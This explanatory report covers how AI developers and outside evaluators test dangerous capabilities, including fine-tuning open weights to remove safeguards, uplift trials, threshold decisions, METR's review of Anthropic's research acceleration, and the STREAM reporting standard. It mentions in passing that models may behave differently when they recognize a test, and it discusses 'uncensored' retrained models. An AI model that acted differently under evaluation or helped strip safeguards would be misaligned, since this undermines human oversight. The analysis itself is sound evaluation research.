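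OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results as part of the release decision and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

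That second comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models. The comparison with the High threshold understates the danger, because the training sets were fairly small, the scaffolds were basic, and the researchers did not try restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. So even a deliberate attempt at the worst case gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

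The cyber intervals are also too narrow. The study labels them 95% intervals, but its method cuts off 5% at each end, which makes them 90% intervals. The method also resamples the attempts on each challenge but not the challenges themselves, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from having a limited set of tasks.

No developer appears to have published a comparable study in 2026, although *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that testing under hostile fine-tuning should be required before any open-weight release. The nearest government counterpart is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, after its launch but before the planned publication of its weights. It scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind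 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But the institutes do not appear to have tested a fine-tuned version, so their result provides little evidence of how capable the model could become if people with the weights fine-tuned it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. During development, the company had found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws with further training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the skill came from security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model practices and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

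Moonshot says it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and it then used an in-house test to measure the effect. The model receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four scores, all measured by Moonshot. Each score is consistent with solving a whole number of tasks out of 21.

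| Model | Reported score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The match suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed. The 95% Wilson intervals would be about 60% to 92% for the released version and 71% to 97% for the other, and a paired comparison would not help much. Even if the released version failed two tasks that the other solved and solved none that the other failed, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided half the time. With 42 tasks and a four-task gap, it would still do so one time in eight. The drop from 90.5% to 81% may be real, but these results are weak evidence for it.

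The rise from K3 is much harder to attribute to chance. The released version solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Removing the data undid 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement. Someone who reads only the headline of AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) might expect the new model to be weaker at hacking than the last one.

For someone who holds the weights, 81% is a lower bound, and making more attempts is one way to raise it. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the released version would exceed 90.5% with five attempts instead of three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would probably need more than five, and it might never solve some tasks.

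The other way is to train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. The 90.5% score gives a rough idea of what this might restore, but retraining could exceed it because Moonshot was not trying to build the best possible hacking model. Nobody appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro after such retraining, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *A Few Steps Further* finds that defenses built into released weights tend to erode as training continues. Reducing the data may also do little in the first place, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini after OpenAI trained it on about half as much of several biology datasets. On the other hand, OpenAI gained almost nothing when it tried to train gpt-oss for hacking. That result may not apply to K3.1 Pro, because general weaknesses held gpt-oss back and K3.1 Pro is a far stronger coding agent.

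Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access also helps defenders, for example by letting them check old code. By Moonshot's own figures, the released version also scores below DeepSeek's open model, but a retrained version at 90.5% would score above it. Wallace and colleagues had warned against relying on comparisons alone, because a series of open releases can reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

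### Improvement after release

People can do more with a model over time even if its weights stay the same, because they build better tools and scaffolds and computing gets cheaper. People who have the weights can also train the model further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training. On Moonshot's test, that training raised the score by almost 48 points in a little over three months, even without the security material. Moonshot has more money and expertise than most people who download a model, but its result shows how much a score measured at release can understate what the model can do after further training.

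A safety margin is meant to allow for this. Testers require stronger safeguards before the measured ability reaches the capability threshold, leaving enough room for whatever they may have missed and whatever may improve. For a time horizon, the rule could be

$$h \times e \times g < T$$

where $h$ is the measured horizon, $e$ allows for the elicitation gap, $g$ allows for later improvement, and $T$ is the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40 hours and a model's measured horizon is six. If testers think better elicitation could double the horizon and improvements before the next test could triple it, the adjusted figure is 36 hours and the model passes. If better elicitation could triple the horizon as well, the figure is 54 hours and the model fails. The result depends as much on the two allowances as on the measurement, so a report that uses a margin should state them and explain where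 they came from.

The right size for the margin $g$ depends on whether the developer can act later. With a hosted model, the margin only has to last until the next test, when the developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. With published weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the margin has to last as long as the model would be useful to an attacker. Newer open models shorten that period by making old ones obsolete, but they also spread the same skills. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore limit access to its skills for only about half a year before an open model offers similar ones.

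### Whether worst-case tests exaggerate the risk

Few attackers could match the one in OpenAI's study, which had a seven-figure computing budget and some of the best training methods in the world. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, and people with that much skill may need less help from a model. Many of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone could complete the whole attack. A regulator who treated every worst-case score as a forecast would restrict models that few people could misuse.

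Retraining a model takes skill, but it only has to happen once, because someone with the skill can share the result with people who have none. Wallace and colleagues point to the many "uncensored" versions of open models that people have already published. This argument is strongest for retraining that removes refusals. It is less clear that anyone would spend millions of dollars on a specialized weapons model and then give it away, although a government or a criminal group could train one for its own use.

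A worst-case test is most informative when the score is low. If a well-funded team with excellent tools can't make a model dangerous, weaker attackers probably can't either. OpenAI made this argument for releasing gpt-oss. A high score doesn't show who could achieve it or how much harm would follow, but uplift trials with people of different skill levels can help answer those questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that evaluators still lack a systematic way to describe the people who might misuse open models, so the choice of attacker is largely a matter of judgment.

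### What outside evaluators can conclude

Outside evaluators often can't run a worst-case test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into what they can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

An evaluator who gets the model only after release can test the public product, which is enough to judge what an ordinary user can do. But guardrails may hide the model's full ability, and usage limits may allow too few runs for a precise estimate. With black-box access before release, evaluators can send requests and read the outputs. If the developer also gives them a version without refusals and switches off its filters, they can estimate the underlying ability and how much protection the safeguards add. Seeing the model's written reasoning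 helps them tell a refusal from a real failure.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which can make estimates less noisy. Only white-box access, which includes the ability to fine-tune, lets evaluators test directly what someone who stole or downloaded the weights could do. Without white-box access, an outside team can't rule out that fine-tuning would make the model dangerous, however many questions the team asks it.

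Short testing periods especially limit what evaluators can conclude when a model fails a dangerous task. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while some assessments last more than 20 working days. In a few days, evaluators may be unable to repair a faulty scaffold, rerun noisy tests or design new ones for an unfamiliar model. If the model fails, the safest conclusion is that this team did not find the ability in this version in the time available. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

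More time and information can also correct false alarms, because evaluators can rerun a test that gave a surprising result and learn how the developer got its own result. Charnock and colleagues classify access into three levels but ran no experiment, so they can't say how much a typical score would change from one level to the next. They match the levels to terms in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They read the code's "best practice" as the lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, which they consider suitable for minor updates or models that pose little systemic risk.

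Developers have reasons to limit deep access, since evaluators who have it could leak trade secrets or details of how the safeguards work, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and interfaces that allow some internal analysis without handing over the weights. Some of the more ambitious technical solutions, such as secure enclaves (protected computing environments that keep the model's contents hidden), are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

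## How an uncertain result becomes a claim about a threshold

Once testers have a result, the developer has to say whether the model is above or below a capability threshold. If the threshold is a number $T$ and the 95% interval runs from $L$ to $U$, the result supports "below" when $U$ is less than $T$ and "above" when $L$ is greater than $T$. When $T$ falls inside the interval, testers can't rule the capability out, and the developer still has to decide what to do.

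Real cases are rarely this simple, because the interval accounts only for chance variation and most thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's High level in biology, for example, depends on whether a model could "meaningfully" help a novice. The test may also be much easier or harder than causing the harm that the threshold describes, which affects what a pass or a failure can show.

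### Ruling a capability out or in

A rule-out test checks for a skill that any dangerous model would need, such as basic knowledge of virology. A model that fails probably isn't dangerous, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger because many harmless models have the same knowledge. A rule-in test requires the model to do something close to the harm itself, such as carry out a complete attack on a realistic company network. A model that passes probably has the capability, but the test is so hard that failing it is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

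Suppose testers start with a 20% suspicion that a model is dangerous. Let $s$ be the chance that a dangerous model would pass a test and $f$ the chance that a harmless one would. After a pass, the probability that the model is dangerous becomes

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2\,s}{0.2\,s + 0.8\,f}$$

After a failure, $1-s$ replaces $s$ and $1-f$ replaces $f$. Here are the results for two invented tests:

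| Test | Dangerous model passes | Harmless model passes | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out | 98% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Rule-in | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% |

Poor elicitation weakens rule-out tests the most. If a dangerous model passes only 70% of the time because of a bad scaffold, a model that fails still has a 13% chance of being dangerous, instead of 1%.

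Rule-out tests also become less useful as models improve. Once nearly every new model passes, the test can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, and developers need harder tests or trials with people. Anthropic reached this point with LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and stopped treating it as a valid rule-out test for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

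OpenAI published an early uplift trial in January 2024. In the trial, 50 biology experts and 50 students completed written tasks about creating a biological threat, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, but OpenAI reported that the gains were not statistically significant. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had corrected for testing several outcomes at once, which raises the standard of evidence for each, and that the gain among experts would have been significant without the correction.

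Such corrections protect against false alarms. With five outcomes, for instance, a common correction lowers the cutoff for each from 5% to 1%. This is sensible for a scientist who wants to avoid reporting an effect that isn't there, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test.

An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when the model has no effect. A result that isn't significant is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. When power is low, a trial will probably find no significant difference whether or not the model helps.

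### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet with AI tools blocked. In the other, 77 people could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

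Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modeled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
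|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (just short of significance, P = 0.059) |
| A typical task, from a model pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The headline finding was no significant difference in the main outcome. But an upper end of 2.62 means that the data are compatible with models raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. They are also compatible with models cutting it by three quarters. (The pooled estimate has the same upper end by coincidence.)

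The trial had little statistical power because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and surveyed experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. They calculated that, at the completion rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%. A 90% chance of detecting that effect would have required roughly 440 people in each group.

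This result puts the models below the threshold if only a tripling of success counts as dangerous, because the whole interval is below that. But the trial can't rule out a doubling, if that is enough to count. Hong and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed definition of meaningful uplift, so two developers could publish this result and draw opposite conclusions from it.

Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, most of the evidence suggests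 a modest benefit.

These results apply to novices who had four hours of training in using AI. In the group with access to AI models, 40% never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, and both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The models they tested are also more than a year old.

Novices gain far more from AI models on computer tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. A doubling is below this interval but inside the laboratory interval. Computer tasks are better for ruling out an ability than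 for showing that someone has it, because someone who can't plan an experiment is unlikely to carry one out. Zhang's result therefore removes a reason for reassurance, but it doesn't show that a novice could make a pathogen.

### Stronger safeguards without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include filters aimed at weapons requests and tighter security for the model's weights. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 with ordinary protections because it judged that model to be below the threshold. OpenAI later used the same reasoning when it treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology.

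Decisions like these put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. They also make the reasoning behind a verdict of "below the threshold" more important, because a developer with weak tests could say "cannot rule out" about almost any model.

Critics found this reasoning mostly missing from the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2025. OpenAI called its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why it still placed o3 below the High threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI argued that its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. It didn't say what score would have changed its conclusion.

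The other two companies had similar gaps. Google DeepMind supported its biology verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice results and no human comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't say what they meant or which ones decided the outcome. Elicitation made the results more uncertain. One of Google DeepMind's AI research scores rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts instead of one.

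None of this shows that the models were dangerous, and the critics accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores looked low enough to support its conclusion. A developer can also fairly answer that it bases its conclusion on expert judgment and open-ended testing as well as scores, so no single pass mark decides it. That explains why there is no formula, but the developer can still describe its judgment and say what evidence would reverse it.

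In a more recent review, from May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models up to Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR instead based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

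### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn of 2026, the main question had become whether AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says its newest released model isn't close to doing. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that two years of ordinary progress happen in one. For the second, it must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

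METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to measure that pace. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this range a "CI", but METR attached no probability to it. The range reflects the team's judgment after seeing many kinds of evidence.

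Anthropic scores its models on its own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Reading that interval loosely as a probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds 2.

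Even that is too precise, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

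The baseline may also be too low. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the company's fastest sustained progress without much help from AI, but METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than the average METR used, an estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

METR's tentative view is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. That is below 2, but the policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling, so 80% would be enough.

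### Why a doubling may need a tenfold gain in labor

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This doesn't show that the company is far past its threshold, because the policy distinguishes between doubling progress and doubling researchers' productivity.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how the two figures could be consistent. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share $a$ of progress and computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve $1 + 1/a$ times as fast. That is three times as fast if $a$ is one half, and 2.5 times if it is two thirds.

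Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so labor has to rise by the square of the gain in algorithms. Assuming a two- to threefold gain, Cotra gets a four- to ninefold rise in labor, then raises the estimate to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find. The agreement with the polls is weak evidence, because staff voted with emoji reactions and Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

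### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

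In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, took a stronger position after reading the public assessment. Anthropic changed its position within days.

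| Source | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report | August | Not crossed as of July 15 |
| METR's review | November 5 | Plausibly crossed by July 15, though most relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean against |
| Cotra | November 6 | Already crossed, judging by progress up to October |
| Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Not met by this model, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
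| Anthropic's share prospectus | November 10 | Met, because of expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to because they cover different dates and evidence. Zinner points out that Anthropic's two November statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

A rule that waited for a faster benchmark trend would always respond late, because the trend appears only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic has admitted in its filings that it did not recognize a significant past acceleration until after it had happened. Allowing the company to act on expectations can avoid this delay, but outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

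The redactions make this worse. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

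The public can examine the benchmark estimates, but they run from 1.1 to 2.9, too wide a range to show whether the true figure is above 2. For a firmer conclusion, readers have to trust METR's judgment more than METR says it would like. Publishing the redacted evidence might not end the dispute either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it.

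### How much evidence should trigger action

A developer can act sensibly without settling whether a model is above or below a threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is above it. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a missed danger, counting only the harm that stronger safeguards would have prevented, and let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm. Applying the safeguards has the lower expected cost when

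$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If acting unnecessarily is as bad as missing a real danger, the developer should act once danger is more likely than not. If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad, the developer should act at any probability above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

Weighing the harm of a missed danger against the harm of a false alarm can reverse the conclusion usually drawn from an uplift trial. The pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues implies, very roughly, a 13% chance that AI models at least doubled novices' success on a typical task. If the threshold is a doubling and a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, 13% is more than enough to justify stronger safeguards, even though the trial found no significant difference.

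False alarms do cause problems when filters refuse legitimate biologists and security researchers, or when delays keep useful tools from people who would benefit. The severity of these problems also depends on the response, so one threshold can sensibly trigger several actions at different levels of probability. Closer monitoring causes little disruption and makes sense on weak evidence, while withdrawing a model or halting its development is much more disruptive and needs a higher probability or a worse potential harm.

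Anthropic's research threshold leads mostly to the less burdensome kind of response. Zinner describes plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behavior by staff or models, improve security, and publish risk reports for outside review. At a 40% chance that the pace has doubled, these measures are worthwhile if a missed danger would be more than 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. That condition is hard to dispute, so the company had good reason to act before anyone could show that the pace had more than doubled.

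Developers may still require too much evidence of danger. A developer bears much of the cost of a false alarm through lost sales and delayed releases, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore wait for more evidence than the public would want. This is a good reason for a regulator, rather than the developer, to decide before testing begins how large a chance of danger is acceptable.

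## What published reports disclose and what standards ask for

Outsiders learn how a developer tested a model mostly from the model report, which the developer publishes with the model. Developers have largely decided for themselves what to put in it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., August 2025) proposes a list of what a report needs to contain for outsiders to check its conclusions.

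### The STREAM standard

STREAM, the "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risk. It does not fully cover red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful output from a model, or uplift trials. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

The three lead authors each drafted a list of common shortcomings in recent reports, building on an earlier checklist by a co-author, Luca Righetti. They merged the lists and revised the combined version after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real reports, and the group clarified the wording based on their feedback.

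The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat (three criteria), its construction and grading (nine), elicitation (three), the model's performance (three), the comparison with people or another baseline (five), and the interpretation of the results (five). Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one benchmark.

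Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and further requirements for a full point. Information counts only if it appears in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report open to independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies. These six criteria bear most directly on uncertainty and test conditions:

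| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions testers used, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If testers did not use the released version, an estimate of how its capabilities differ |
| Active safeguards | Which safeguards were on in each test, and whether testers tried to get past them or used a version with fewer | How hard testers tried, or why they did not; how far refusals affected the results |
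| Elicitation | How testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, what tools and scaffold it had, and any fine-tuning | Detailed methods, including how testers designed the prompts, the fine-tuning data, limits on tokens or time, and settings such as temperature |
| Uncertainty and runs | A confidence interval with its level, or another measure such as a standard error | The number of runs per model, with the uncertainty in text, a table or a clearly labeled graph |
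| Alternative conditions | Results under major changes relevant to safety, such as different safeguards or tools, or a statement that testers did not try any | Summary statistics for each condition, or a reason for not testing any |
| Falsification | What results or other evidence could have significantly changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party |

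The interpretation group also requires developers to say how much the model might improve over the next three to six months through better tools and elicitation. If they plan to publish the weights, they must also look 12 to 24 months ahead. They must also say how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether there were any notable disagreements about them.

A report must state its token budget to get full credit for elicitation, but it can get half a point without doing so. The budget can change an evaluation score more than chance does.

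A developer can also get full credit on the uncertainty criterion with an interval that is too narrow. In the standard's sample answers, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of ten and doubling the result gives 5.2 points, the distance from the average to each end of the interval. The interval therefore seems to include only the variation between runs on the same questions, and not the uncertainty from having a limited set of questions.

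Meeting the whole standard could take a lot of time, and safety teams often work to tight launch schedules. Eighteen of the criteria can apply separately to each benchmark, so a report with six benchmarks could need as many as 113 answers. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many answers take only a few sentences and that developers can give shared details once, and they provide a three-page template. This is a good reply for information testers already have, such as the temperature or the number of runs. Testing a group of human experts costs much more, but a developer can instead explain why it did not and offer another comparison.

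### What three reports from 2025 left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled any differences. They also invited the companies to dispute the results. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the audit describes existing practice rather than compliance with the standard.

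| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | Details included | Details missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for a test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 for long-form biorisk questions | Human scores on a virology test; a clear account of how OpenAI had changed the protocol test | Labeled confidence intervals on the virology test |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any benchmark | Human scores on the virology test; thresholds for individual benchmarks | Labeled confidence intervals on the virology test; an example from a private 33-question weapons test |
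| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any benchmark | Labeled confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly in one or more of the three reports, and eight were met fully. Each company could therefore improve its reports considerably by copying what the others already did. Some of the missing details, such as the number of questions or the human scores, were in the benchmarks' original papers.

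Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the experts took a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three: example questions, full details of elicitation, and which results would have falsified the developer's conclusion. The reports gave some basic information about elicitation, but not enough for a reader to judge whether a better setup would have raised the scores.

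Other critics had also complained that the 2025 reports lacked falsification conditions, because developers did not say what would have changed their minds. OpenAI's safety framework refers to "indicative thresholds", which the company sets in advance but had not published in this form.

To leave room for judgment, Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk, and that they be free to revise it later. In STREAM's sample answer, a fictional company raises its risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. These include an uplift of 30 percentage points among novices and scores above the expert average on two benchmarks. The company could still depart from the rule, but readers would know that it had.

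### When a well-reported test is still a poor one

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can meet their standard with a badly flawed test, and they warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Good reporting can help others find the flaws in a test.

OpenAI's o3 report includes a version of a virology test in which the model picks one answer from several. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may have had a ceiling that hid the improvement.

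OpenAI stated which answer format it used, but it could not have compared that format with SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published the method after the o3 report. A confidence interval would not have shown whether the test was too easy. Readers needed to know the answer format to suspect that it was, and someone had to run the harder version to find out.

### Uncertainty in reports from autumn 2026

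Newer reports disclose more of the uncertainty in their verdicts. Anthropic now distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, and added that "we hold this judgment with some uncertainty".

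This partly meets STREAM's criterion on uncertainties and disagreements. For full credit, a developer must also summarize them and explain how it dealt with them. The phrase doesn't indicate how likely Anthropic thinks it is that the model has reached CB-2. In June, Anthropic had called the same judgment about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models. Readers can't tell from these words whether the company had become more or less confident by September.

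The June report was more informative about conditions. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sentence specifies the model version and the kind of attacker, so readers know not to apply it to an ordinary user of Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on September 3 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to the overview, "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That sentence makes the result conditional on tools and access that it does not define.

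Readers need the elicitation details behind Anthropic's verdict more than those behind OpenAI's, because weak elicitation can make a model seem to lack an ability it has.

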